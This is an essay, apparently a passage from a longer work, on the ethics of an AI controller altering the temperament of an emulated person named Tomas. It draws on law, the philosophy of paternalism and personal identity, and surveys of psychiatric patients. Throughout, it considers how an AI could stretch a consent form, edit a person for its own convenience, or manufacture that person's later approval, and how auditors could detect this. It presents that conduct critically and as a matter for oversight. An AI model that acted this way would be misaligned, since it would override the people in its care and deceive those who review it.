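In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a psychiatric patient agrees in advance to involuntary treatment during a future crisis. The patient can't revoke it during the kind of crisis it was written for. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives, but German law does not.

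Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied what patients think of self-binding. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. Of these, 77% thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. The researchers then analysed the written reasons of 565 people who had clearly understood the question.

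| View of self-binding | People who gave reasons | Most common reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (89% of this group) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems with writing or applying a directive (97%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | The same practical problems (51%) |

Many supporters described becoming unwell as a clear change into a state in which they couldn't make good decisions. Some said they became a different person. Fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment in time or preventing suicide. One supporter who had given staff permission to detain them wrote that it "gives back the power to me".

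Opponents often worried that a directive would be out of date by the time anyone used it. Forty percent of them thought their decisions while unwell could still be valid, and forty percent raised concerns about rights or respect. One person enjoyed being manic and said it moved their life on in ways that were impossible in hospital. This person expected a psychiatrist to push them to sign away those periods too.

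The percentages probably don't represent everyone with bipolar disorder. Only 5.6% of the people emailed completed either this questionnaire or a parallel one for carers, and most of those who gave reasons were white British women. The question also opened with a statement that some people consider self-binding a good idea. The reasons are more useful than the percentages, because most of those who gave them had been in hospital for their mental health and knew what they would be binding themselves against.

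Those reasons don't transfer easily to Tomas. The supporters mostly rejected the judgement of their unwell selves, whereas he only half regretted his anger and thought it was sometimes right. In this he is closer to the person who valued being manic. Most respondents also seemed to assume that staff would overrule them only after they had lost the capacity to decide, and Tomas could be furious without losing that capacity. Finally, bipolar episodes usually end, so the patient can later review the directive and revoke it. If the AI permanently weakened Tomas's temper, he could never review the decision as the man he was before.

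Tomas could have written a narrower directive, asking the AI to pause him whenever he was about to hit someone and let him decide what to do once he had calmed down. That would have resembled what the respondents supported.

### Whether a signature binds the copies

The AI might start several copies of Tomas, all of whom would remember signing the form. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) asks whether the first emulated person would have to honour a contract they had no part in signing, and whether a volunteer could withdraw their data once the emulation was living as a separate individual. Donors to the Human Genome Project couldn't remove their DNA sequences from the public database, but an emulation, unlike a DNA sequence, could object to how people use it.

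IEET's essay treats the copy and the original as one person, so if the original agrees to the copying, the copy has agreed too. On this view, copying yourself is like having plastic surgery, because you are changing only yourself. *Replication Ethics* (2017) casts doubt on the premise that the copy and the original are one person. Even if an emulation is conscious, it may not be the same person as the original in the way that you are the same person you were a second ago.

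Consent to an edit may not depend on whether a copy is Tomas. If he is, he can withdraw his consent just as Tomas could. If he is somebody else, Tomas had no power to consent for him. Either way, a competent copy can refuse the edit, and one copy's consent doesn't bind the others. The form can still guide the AI before a copy wakes, since it is the best evidence of what that copy will want.

Contracts are harder, because people can't usually cancel them by changing their minds. If a copy is the same person, he may owe what Tomas owed. But courts in Britain and America generally won't force anyone to perform a contract for personal work and usually award money instead. And if Tomas had promised a company one year of work and it started a thousand copies of him, the company couldn't fairly demand a year from each.

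The short story "Lena", by Sam Hughes (under the name qntm), is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first runnable brain scan. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, volunteers for the scan and at first approves each copy that researchers make. Later the file spreads without his permission. He tries to stop this, but courts rule that he has no right to control how others use the scan. People keep running copies of him to do enormous amounts of work.

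The copies are popular partly because they wake up cheerful and eager to help. Acevedo made the scan before anyone understood what would happen to such copies, so each one starts out with the trust he had that day and knows nothing of his later objections. A copy's enthusiasm is for a project that ended long ago, so it doesn't prove consent, though a controller could claim that it does. The AI should therefore tell any copy of Tomas what has happened since the scan, including what other copies have said about the edit, before it treats his willingness as consent.

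### Reading Tomas's form

Tomas agreed to "repair of damage". Repairing something means returning it to an earlier condition, and the natural one here is Tomas's condition shortly before he died. The AI therefore has to ask whether a change would make the emulation more like Tomas as he was then. If the scan recorded his temper correctly, weakening it would make the emulation less like him, so the form doesn't cover that change.

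Some repairs would make Tomas calmer. If the cutting destroyed part of a circuit that had helped him restrain himself, the emulation would be more violent than he ever was, and restoring that circuit would be repair. But if the cutting destroyed part of a circuit that had made him angry, he would wake up unusually placid, and the same clause would permit the AI to restore his temper. A controller that corrects only the damage that would make him angrier is using the clause to change him.

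An auditor could look for this pattern by having an independent team estimate the missing parameters too. If both were trying to restore the same man, the AI's estimates should make him calmer than the team's about half the time. If the AI's estimates made him calmer on all twenty of a set of independent parameters, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in a million. Real parameters wouldn't be fully independent, so the true probability would be higher, but the AI should still have to explain its estimates.

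The AI has more room to adjust Tomas when the damage is worse, because it has to infer more of the lost connections from averages or from what people remember of him. Most practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues thought that, even with rapid cooling, a brain would probably reach the point where nobody could trace 95% of its synapses between a few hours and a few days after the heart stopped. But not every loss needs repair. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, without significantly changing the neurons' preferences for lines at particular angles. If a gap doesn't affect how Tomas thinks or feels, the AI has no reason to use it to adjust him.

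A controller could also stretch the word "damage". It could call the temper damage because Tomas lost friends over it, although the form is about damage to his brain, not to his friendships. It could also compare him with the average person and call the differences defects, which would let it make him more ordinary under a clause meant to restore him.

An old injury is a harder case. Suppose Tomas hit his head in a car accident at nineteen and became more irritable afterwards. The accident damaged his brain, and the scan recorded the damage correctly. He might be delighted to have it repaired, or he might feel that he had been this man for most of his life and didn't want to change back. The form doesn't settle the matter. When the wording of a standard contract is unclear, courts often read it against the party that drafted it. The company drafted this one, and an AI that takes over its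 files shouldn't get a more generous reading than the company would.

The form doesn't forbid the temper edit either. Tomas may well agree to it when asked, and might even be grateful. But his inability to answer while stored doesn't justify the AI making the edit then, because the AI can ask him if it can wake him, and a calmer temper doesn't benefit him unless he wakes.

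## Changing a person for their own good

Suppose Tomas refuses the edit, or nobody can get a trustworthy answer from him. The AI may still believe he would be happier without his temper. Parents, doctors and governments often interfere with people for that kind of reason, and philosophers call such interference paternalism.

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about dementia) gives three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). Someone acts paternalistically towards you if they interfere with your liberty or autonomy, without your consent, and only because they believe it will make you better off or otherwise serve your interests or values. You don't have to object to the interference or even know about it, so a secret edit to Tomas's temper could qualify. But an AI that wanted Tomas to be happier might also want him to be less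 trouble, and Gerald Dworkin leaves open whether interference with such mixed motives counts as paternalism.

### Mill's objection and Feinberg's exception

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". It may be a good reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him or punish him for refusing.

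Mill wrote that over "his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", a line that Liberty Fund singles out as his great principle. He was writing about laws and public opinion, which put pressure on what people do, whereas a direct edit changes Tomas's will instead of compelling him to act against it. An AI might take this difference for a loophole, but it would be strange to protect a man's choices while leaving others free to rewrite his mind.

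In an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill. The first is utilitarian. People usually know their own interests better than officials do, so interference tends to leave them worse off. This supports only a presumption against interfering, which an AI that could inspect Tomas's whole mind might rebut. The second is that choosing for oneself has a value of its own. Mill thought a person's way of living could be best because it was "his own mode", even if it wasn't the best in itself. Knowing more about Tomas than he does would not help the AI rebut this second argument.

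Even Mill allowed some interference, such as holding back a man who is about to step onto a damaged bridge, if you can't make him understand the danger, until you find out whether he knows. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a general distinction from cases like this. Arneson sets it out in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* before attacking it. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that aren't really their own because they were threatened, mistaken about the facts, or too drunk or upset to think. Hard paternalism also overrides choices that competent adults make voluntarily. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, at least as a basis for criminal law. He asked only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he set a higher standard when the likely harm was greater or harder to undo.

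On this view, the AI may stop an enraged Tomas from ending a friendship that he will want back in the morning. If he says calmly the next day that he does not want his temper changed, soft paternalism does not permit the AI to change it. The AI also cannot justify an edit as soft paternalism because a calmer Tomas would be grateful for it. Arneson gives the example of young people who start smoking although they know that older smokers regret it. Their choice is still voluntary, so Feinberg's principle leaves it to the person choosing now.

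### Whether an unwanted impulse is a person's own

An AI could argue that the edit is soft paternalism because the temper isn't really Tomas's. He regrets it, so perhaps it is something that happens to him, like a fever, and removing it would leave the real Tomas untouched.

The best-known support for this idea is philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will, which is covered in course notes from Pomona College. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him to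 act, but it does, and he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is just as addicted but is delighted about it, and Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would have craved it whether or not he wanted to.

If Tomas were like the unwilling addict, the AI could claim that it was removing something foreign to him, but if he were like the willing addict, it would be removing something he had made his own. Tomas apologises for his outbursts and also thinks they protected him. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt allows that someone whose second-order desires conflict may have no settled second-order volition. If that is true of Tomas, an AI that treated only his regret as the real Tomas would be deciding a question that he had left open.

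Real people may be more like Tomas than like either addict. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan recalls feeling little conflict about smoking itself when she was a smoker. T. M. Scanlon suggests that a desire may belong to us because of its role in our lives, whether or not we freely adopted it. Tomas's temper is probably his by that test, because so much else in his life depends on it.

Even if he fully disowned the temper, that wouldn't give the AI permission to remove it. The unwilling addict has a clear view of his addiction, so anyone who wants to cure him can ask him about it. He might prefer a slow cure to a quick one, or refuse treatment from this particular doctor.

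Douglas's *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011) replies to the bioethicist John Harris, who feared that making people morally better by acting directly on their emotions would take away their freedom to do wrong. Douglas answers that this depends on the change. A powerful new desire to donate to charity, for example, might be a brute desire that restricted Douglas's true self. But he also imagines James, a judge with a racist upbringing, who knows that leftover emotional reactions incline him towards harsher sentences for African-American defendants. A drug that weakened those reactions would remove an obstacle to James's own judgement, and it is hard to see what freedom he would lose.

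An edit could stop Tomas hitting people by making him feel sick whenever he raised a fist, which would add a brute aversion. Another could do it by slowing the surge of anger that stops him listening halfway through an argument, which would remove an obstacle, provided he agrees that he ought to listen. But he thinks some of his anger is right, and weakening that part would go against his judgement. Douglas accepts that aggressive impulses are sometimes desirable, for instance when you see one person assaulting another in the street, so an edit would need fine tuning to the person and the circumstances. The AI can't do that without knowing which of his angry reactions Tomas endorses, and the obvious way to find out is to ask him.

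James would also be taking the drug by his own choice. Douglas was defending people who change their own emotions, so his contrast helps identify edits that would make Tomas freer, but it doesn't justify anyone else making them.

### Blocking an act and altering the will

When the AI stops Tomas's arm, he knows what he wanted to do and can demand to know who stopped him. He can argue that this time he was right, and he might persuade the AI or somebody else to change the policy. If the AI weakens his anger instead, he may no longer feel he has anything to complain about.

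Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, gives another reason to prefer blocking. He distinguishes overruling people in the name of their own deeper or better-considered values from overruling them in the name of someone else's. The first is easier to justify, especially if the person could come to recognise those values by thinking it over. But someone who sincerely believed the person could do this would interfere only in ways that left them able to. Blocking a punch meets that condition. Editing Tomas until he agrees would be closer to what Ben-Moshe calls nonrational conversion, which he groups with being hit on the head with a hammer.

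Side effects are a further worry. Birks and Buyx, in *Punishing Intentions and Neurointerventions*, note that drugs meant to reduce sexual offending also reduce the desire for sex with consenting adults. They doubt that better technology will solve this, because brain networks are so interconnected that even the smallest electrodes have unintended effects on other functions. An AI could target single synapses, but that precision won't separate Tomas's temper from his loyalty or his enjoyment of an argument if the same circuits contribute to them.

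Birks and Buyx also argue that changing someone's desires by bypassing their own thinking harms them even if it causes no suffering. Prison changes people's minds too, but that is usually a foreseen effect rather than the purpose, and many philosophers think intended harm is harder to justify than foreseen harm. Editing Tomas would change his mind on purpose, while any change from blocking him would be a foreseen side effect. The AI should still care about what years of blocking would do to him, since he might become bitter or give up on other people.

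A good reply in favour of altering the will is that if the AI only blocks Tomas, he keeps all his anger and loses the outlet. He might spend years with an arm that stops in mid-air, while people who know about it provoke him for fun. A calmer Tomas could go to a crowded bar and keep a job, so he would have more options and less frustration. Pugh and Douglas make a similar comparison with prison in *Neurointerventions as Criminal Rehabilitation*. They think a drug that damped only the most extreme violent impulses, in someone who rejected those impulses, would cause much less suffering than incarceration. Someone who enjoyed his aggression and wanted to keep it would lose more.

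Tomas's life may well be better with the edit, but if the AI has to try either blocking or editing first, blocking leaves him better able to choose later. If the blocking becomes unbearable, he can ask for the edit next week. After an edit, he could ask the AI to restore his temper from a saved state, but he would have lost much of his motive for asking.

### The case from welfare

Arneson thinks that an absolute ban on hard paternalism is fanaticism. Rights protect people's interests, and some infringements damage those interests much more than others. Someone who shoots a man falling from a tall building infringes his right to life but shortens his life by only a couple of seconds. A seat-belt law takes away very little of a driver's control over their life, while a theocracy that prescribes every important choice takes away nearly all of it. Arneson concludes that we should sometimes interfere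 even with a voluntary choice, if the interference is slight enough and the good at stake for the person is large enough.

Suppose an AI had good evidence that Tomas, an emulated person who might live for centuries, had a temper that would drive away everyone he loved within ten years. One small edit to his mind might spare him hundreds of years of loneliness. It is hard to insist that his right to choose must outweigh that loneliness, however long it lasts.

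Arneson's comparison counts against most edits of this kind. A seat belt restricts one activity, but a change of temperament affects how Tomas makes almost every later decision. A change of values comes close to the theocracy, except that he wouldn't notice it. There is also some reason to doubt the forecast. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 publications on biomedical ways of making people morally better and found remarkably little attention to safety and side effects. If the AI could foresee his loneliness, it could also describe it to him, which might be enough to change his mind.

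It is also unclear what counts as a better life. Imagine a slave owner who edits his slaves until they love their work and want nothing else. They are happier than before and have fewer frustrated desires. If welfare consists only of pleasant feelings or satisfied desires, and the owner was never going to free them, the edit made them better off. A controller could use the same reasoning to justify deleting the wish behind any complaint. Isaiah Berlin raised a similar objection to defining freedom as the absence of frustrated desires, since a tyrant could then free people by conditioning them to want less.

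Defenders of the welfare case can answer that a good life includes governing oneself, but only some accounts of self-government help them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a group of views, Frankfurt's among them, on which people govern themselves if their motives fit their higher-order attitudes, wherever those attitudes came from. An addict with no objection to his addiction passes this test, and so does an edited slave who is glad to serve. Other views require the ability to respond to reasons or to question one's own attitudes. On some of those views, people whose reasoning others have manipulated don't govern themselves. Defenders who include this stronger kind of self-government in welfare can condemn the slave owner, but they must then also count the AI's overruling of Tomas as a loss to him, to weigh against whatever he gains from being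 calmer.

The welfare case for altering someone's mind is strongest when there is little dispute that the person is suffering terribly, would hate their condition by their own standards, and is unable to make decisions.

### A person in agony who cannot decide

Suppose a fault in the scan leaves Tomas in continuous terror from the moment his emulation starts. He screams, doesn't recognise his own name and can't follow a question. Gerald Dworkin describes a justification for paternalism in such cases, that all of us would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motives. For example, knowing that anyone can become depressed, we might all accept short-term intervention to prevent suicide. Almost everyone would also accept being rescued from terror like Tomas's.

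If Tomas is running at a thousand times natural speed, each minute the AI spends deliberating lasts nearly 17 hours for him, so it should pause him at once. Hospitals can't do this for their patients. Tomas doesn't suffer while he is paused, so his agony doesn't justify choosing an edit just because it's the quickest. But the AI can't leave him paused forever, because that would be little better for him than death.

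The law on emergency and compulsory treatment offers some guidance about what to do next. Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone treating a person who lacks capacity must first consider whether something less restrictive of the person's rights and freedom would work as well. The Mental Health Act 1983, which also applies in England and Wales, gives doctors more power in one respect, because they may give a detained patient some psychiatric treatment even if the patient is competent and refuses. But it limits what they may do in an emergency without the usual safeguards:

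- To save the patient's life, they may give any treatment that is immediately necessary.
- To prevent a serious deterioration, they may not give irreversible treatment.
- To relieve serious suffering, they may give only treatment that is neither irreversible nor hazardous.

Surgery that destroys brain tissue to treat a mental disorder normally requires the patient's consent as well as independent approval.

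By these standards, the AI could repair the damaged fear circuit, which Tomas's consent form covers anyway. If it failed to find the fault, it could reduce his terror just enough for him to understand where he was, and set the change to end at a fixed time unless he asked to keep it. It could not also weaken his temper, just as a surgeon who removes an unconscious patient's burst appendix may not also straighten his nose.

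Being able to restore a saved state does not make every edit reversible, though a controller might claim that it does. Under the Mental Health Act, a treatment is irreversible if it has unfavourable psychological consequences that nobody can undo. If Tomas were restored to an earlier state, he would lose everything he had lived through since, which is itself a serious consequence.

It can also be hard to tell which option is least restrictive. According to *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention*, many jurisdictions allow quarantine without consent but often prohibit medical treatment without it, perhaps because they value bodily integrity above freedom of movement. The article questions that ranking, given how much our most valuable relationships depend on moving about and meeting people. For Tomas, the choice might be between a year alone in a quiet room and a mild but lasting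 edit, and some people would prefer the edit. Once he can answer, the AI should ask him which he would find less restrictive.

Some people in extreme distress can still make their own decisions. Tomas might wake up clear-headed, learn that everyone he knew is dead and ask the AI to delete him. Ben-Moshe discusses a similar patient, Mr R., who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident. A few days after the accident, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator, although two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. Ben-Moshe suggests that the doctors might refuse for a time, because Mr R. may not yet be thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by. If he still wants to die after talking it through over a long period, they should accept that this may be what he really values. The AI could similarly delay deleting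 Tomas, but it shouldn't edit away his grief and then ask him again.

### From changing his surroundings to changing his values

The requirement to use the least restrictive means also suggests an order in which to try the options for managing Tomas's temper when he isn't in crisis. The table ranks them by how well he could still judge the change, object to it and undo it.

| Option | What Tomas keeps | Could his own good justify it without his consent? |
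|---|---|---|
| Warn him where his temper is leading | Everything | It needs no such justification |
| Change his surroundings openly | His mind as it was, and the ability to change them back | Yes, if the change is modest |
| Block an act or pause him | His anger and his grounds for complaint | Briefly, while he can't think clearly |
| Damp his anger for a fixed time | His values and memories, and his old temper afterwards | Only if he can't decide and milder steps would leave him suffering |
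| Weaken his temper permanently | His values and memories | Only if he will never be able to decide and would otherwise suffer badly |
| Erase a memory | His values, with less evidence to apply them to | As for a permanent change of temper, and only if the memory itself causes the suffering |
| Change his values | Little that he could use to judge the change | No |

Changing someone's surroundings can be effective. Douglas describes a man who keeps cheating on his partners and decides to avoid the places that tempt him. Avoiding them acts on his desires without correcting any mistaken belief, yet hardly anyone would object. Some people with aggressive tendencies also avoid their triggers. The AI could offer Tomas a quieter street, and he could move back if he got bored there.

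The order can have exceptions. Decades of blocking might be worse for Tomas than a mild edit, and he might say so. That would be a good reason for the AI to offer him the edit again, but not to make it without asking.

Changing Tomas's values comes last partly because it tends to serve a different aim. Gerald Dworkin distinguishes making people's lives go better from making them better people, which may not improve their lives. If Tomas were changed to find his anger shameful, he might be a better man but more miserable. Mill held that neither a person's physical good nor their moral good justifies compelling them.

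### Kindness and the controller's convenience

The options near the bottom of the table are often the most convenient for the AI. Warning Tomas takes time, running a separate street takes computing power, and blocking his punches means watching him constantly. If the AI made Tomas ashamed of his anger, he would restrain himself and no one else would have to do anything further. A controller therefore has the most to gain from some of the changes that are hardest to justify, and it can describe all of them as being for Tomas's own good.

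Mill observed that wherever one class is dominant, much of a country's morality comes from that class's interests and its feelings of superiority. His examples include the morality between planters and the people they enslaved, and between men and women. Similarly, an AI that housed a million emulated people could sincerely come to regard calmness as a virtue because calm people are easy to house.

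Something similar has happened with cruder technology. In 1969 the Yale physiologist José Delgado, who had once stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain, published a book about controlling behaviour with electrodes. He hoped the technique would help create a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months, Douglas reports, other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots, and people later used it in attempts to "cure" homosexuality.

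An outsider reviewing the AI's decisions should check whether the AI caused the distress it proposes to treat. If Tomas is furious because he has spent a year alone in a small room, he needs company more than an edit. The outsider should also look at which people the AI chooses to help. Some emulated people will be too timid and would be happier if they complained more. If the AI has calmed four hundred angry people and never made a timid one bolder, it is probably choosing people by how much trouble they cause.

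## Checking who remains after the change and what their approval shows

An edit can benefit Tomas only if he survives it. If weakening his temper replaced him with a calmer man who had his memories and name, Tomas would gain nothing, even if that man were delighted. The AI will probably cite as proof the edited man's insistence that he is still Tomas and is glad of the change. Neither claim proves much until someone has checked how much of Tomas is left and what made him glad.

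### Connectedness and continuity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described two relations that might make a later person count as you. One is psychological connectedness, which Dresser appealed to in her argument about old instructions. It consists of direct links such as memories, beliefs, intentions, lasting desires and character traits. You are far more connected to yourself yesterday than to yourself at five. Parfit calls connectedness strong when the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number in almost anyone's ordinary life.

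Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember nothing about being five and share none of that child's beliefs. But she is strongly connected to the woman she was yesterday, who was strongly connected to the woman of the day before. This chain runs back to the child, so she is continuous with the child even though the two are hardly connected.

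On the psychological account of identity, a later person is you if they are psychologically continuous with you, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with you in the same way. The last condition is needed because one person can't be identical with two. Parfit concluded that identity matters less than people suppose, and that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity. If the AI started two copies of Tomas, neither would strictly be Tomas, yet both would remember his life and carry on his plans, and it would be odd for him to think this as bad as dying. Connectedness can be partial, and Parfit thought someone could reasonably care less about a future self with whom they will have few connections. If he is right, a benefit to a heavily edited man counts for less as a benefit to the Tomas who exists now.

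A large edit reduces connectedness by however many links it breaks, but whether continuity survives also depends on how quickly they are broken. If the AI destroyed most of Tomas's memories, values and traits in one night, continuity would end. If it spread the same changes over a year, Tomas would be strongly connected to himself from each day to the next, so continuity would hold, even though the man at the end could be exactly the same in both cases. If only continuity mattered, a controller could turn Tomas into anybody, and he would still count as having survived as long as the changes were gradual enough.

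Parfit imagined a surgeon with a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of a patient's memories and traits with Napoleon's. After a few switches the patient is still himself, and after all of them he has Napoleon's mind, but it is hard to believe that any single switch made the difference between surviving and dying. Parfit thought the question "Would that be me?" was empty for cases in the middle, because once we know which of the patient's memories and traits remain, there is no further fact to discover. So if an AI reported only whether Tomas had survived, it would leave out how much of him had survived, which is the most useful information.

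Who chose the change also matters. If Tomas decides to become calmer and the edit makes him so, his new calm is linked to his old intention. That link is missing if the AI imposes the same edit.

### Fourteen small edits

Suppose each edit leaves 95% of the connections that still join Tomas to the man he was before the first one. After n edits, the share remaining is 0.95^n, which is 60% after 10 edits, 51% after 13 and 49% after 14. An inspector who compared each new version only with the one before would find a 95% match fourteen times in a row and might approve every edit. Comparing the last version with the first would show that more than half of the connections had gone. At one edit a week, about 7% would remain after a year. Gentler edits only delay this loss. If each left 99%, the share would fall below half after the 69th edit.

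The model is crude, and some of its simplifications exaggerate the loss. It assumes that each edit breaks another 5% of the remaining connections. If all fourteen edits adjusted the same few reactions to insults, they would keep changing the same connections, and Tomas might still have 95% of his connections at the end. The model also ignores ordinary change. Someone who naturally lost 5% of their connections each year would also fall below half in fourteen years, and nobody would say they had died. A fair comparison would measure Tomas's loss against how much he would have changed over the same period without the edits.

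Other simplifications hide losses. Breaking one link can weaken others. For example, a calmer Tomas might drift away from the friends he used to defend. Nobody knows how to count psychological links, so a controller could choose a method that gave a reassuring total. Above all, the model treats every link as equal, so forgetting a bus route counts as much as Tomas ceasing to love his sister.

### The traits people treat as essential

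*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American adults on which parts of a mind people consider most important to identity.

| What participants imagined | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A man gets replacement brain tissue and loses one capacity | 148 | On a scale from 1 (still the same man) to 7 (not the same man), losing his conscience scored 4.8, losing his memories or his desires 3.7, losing the ability to recognise objects 2.7, and losing nothing 2.3 |
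| A pill permanently removes one trait | 209 | Removing a moral trait changed the person by 61% on average, a personality trait by 52%, a desire by 40%, a memory by 39% and a perceptual ability by 38% |
| A soul moves into a new body | 318 | Moral traits were the likeliest to move with it |
| Someone is reincarnated with their true self intact | 118 | Participants picked honesty as the surviving trait in 89% of its pairings and intelligence in 38% |
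| An old friend has changed after 40 years | 79 | Moral changes altered the friend's true self by 62% on average, personality changes by 45% and memory changes by 36% |

The replication database FORRT, in its entry on *The essential moral self*, records a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025.

Participants thought that a pill that stopped someone "being a jerk" would change that person by 64%, so they saw removing a fault as a substantial change. *Investigating the Moral Self* also reports that moral change disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does, whether the person gets better or worse. But the ratings for memory loss depended on which memories were lost. Losing memories of commuting to work scored 22%, while losing traumatic memories scored 66%, slightly more than ceasing to be a jerk. By that standard, erasing Tomas's memory of the night he put a man in hospital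 could change him as much as weakening his temper.

These results are also a reason not to measure an edit by how much of the mind it leaves unchanged. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that perceived identity doesn't simply depend on how much mental content a person keeps. An edit could preserve 95% of Tomas's connections and still remove the ones behind the traits his sister would look for.

### What the families of dementia patients noticed

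The experiments used imaginary cases, but some families have watched a real person's mind change. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people through online support groups for patients' relatives and friends. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and self-restraint, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had ALS, which mainly affects movement. Three-quarters of the respondents described a spouse or partner. Another 66 people started the survey but did not finish it.

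Respondents rated how much they sensed that the patient was "still the same person underneath", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally. Strohminger and Nichols used a statistical model to separate the effects of different symptoms. Change in moral traits was by far the best predictor of perceived identity loss (standardised coefficient 0.73). Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect once the model included the other symptoms.

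The same respondent rated both the symptoms and the loss of identity, so a spouse worn down by years of caring might have judged both more harshly. The researchers surveyed each family only once and didn't ask the patients themselves. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people may judge themselves differently, and that losing your memories might matter more to you than to your friends. Tomas might not care that his sister still recognised him if he could no longer remember their childhood.

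A larger limitation is that neither study measures survival. A wife who says that her husband has become a different person may mean that she has lost what she loved in him. She does not usually mean that he has died and that she is free to remarry. Even if most people agreed about identity, that wouldn't settle the philosophical question, just as a survey couldn't settle whether an emulation is conscious.

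People's moral beliefs also affect whether they think a change reveals someone's true self, according to earlier research cited by Strohminger and Nichols. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* suggests that such judgements may come from a general habit of attributing hidden essences to things, since people see many non-human entities as essentially good too. An AI that considers calmness a virtue, or that learned its judgements from people who do, could easily conclude that the calm man was the real Tomas all along.

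The studies are still useful for identifying which edits need the closest scrutiny. On Parfit's account, Tomas would almost certainly survive a somewhat weaker temper, because he would keep his memories, his attachments and most of his opinions. Changing his values is far riskier, because so many of his other psychological connections depend on them.

### Patients who later thought their treatment was right

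If Tomas survives, the AI may say that he will thank it later. Psychiatrists have long justified compulsory treatment partly by arguing, similarly, that patients too ill to see that they need help will see it once they recover. Researchers have tested this theory by asking patients after their treatment.

The psychiatrist Stefan Priebe and colleagues carried out the largest studies. In the EUNOMIA study, they recruited patients admitted involuntarily to hospitals in 11 European countries between 2003 and 2005, and later asked them to rate how right the admission had been, from 0 to 10. A related study followed patients at English hospitals for a year. In the table, a score above the midpoint counts as approval.

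| Hospitals and time since admission | People who answered | Thought it was right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 countries, one month | 1,732 | 55% |
| 11 countries, three months | 1,497 | 63% |
| 20 English hospitals, one month | 371 | 45% |
| 20 English hospitals, three months | 307 | 50% |
| 22 English hospitals, one year | 396 | 40% |

Many patients came to approve, but a large minority, and in England often a majority, did not. Approval didn't steadily grow with time, though the English groups at three months and one year included different people. After three months, approval ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. The patients' diagnoses and symptoms did not explain the differences between countries, so the way hospitals treated people may have mattered.

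All these figures are uncertain because many patients were never interviewed or later dropped out. In the European study, 4,651 patients were eligible, but half never gave a first interview because they had left, were too unwell or refused. Fewer than a third of those eligible answered the question at three months. *Coercion and Treatment Satisfaction Among Involuntary Patients* reports that in England, 778 of 1,570 eligible patients agreed to take part, and researchers reached 546 of them after one month, 473 after three months and 396 after a year. The true approval rate at one year would be about 10% if all the eligible patients they missed had disapproved, and about 85% if all of them had approved. Neither extreme is likely, but patients who avoid an interviewer may well be angrier than those who agree to talk.

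Another study followed people who lacked the ability to make treatment decisions when they entered a large psychiatric hospital, and asked for their views after a month of treatment. Psychiatric News, in *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication*, reports that 83% of those who had fully regained that ability thought others had made the right decisions for them, compared with 41% of the 59 who had not. The group that recovered was small, so the true figure for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%.

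This is the best evidence for trusting later approval, because the people most able to judge were the most likely to approve. But an assessor may more readily consider patients recovered when they agree with their doctors. An AI that decided for itself when Tomas had recovered his judgement could make that bias much worse by treating his gratitude as the sign of recovery and then citing that gratitude as evidence that the treatment was right.

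### Approval that the edit produced

Psychiatric drugs also change people's minds, so even these patients were not judging with exactly the minds they had before. But no doctor can use a drug to change specifically what a patient thinks of the doctor. The patients could still disapprove, and hundreds did, so the others' approval is some evidence that they benefited. If the AI can edit Tomas so that he approves, he will approve whether or not the edit was good for him.

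This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend it. A man who reacts less strongly to provocation may also react less strongly to learning that someone edited him. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may change their own motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, then refuse to change back because of those new motives. Tomas could freely choose the temper edit, lose something he valued and no longer mind the loss.

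How much his approval is worth depends on what the edit changed. If the edit only weakened his impulses, he would still judge the result by his old standards, and he could notice that people had begun to take advantage of him. If the edit made him ashamed of his anger, it would have replaced those standards, and his approval would be engineered consent given after the fact.

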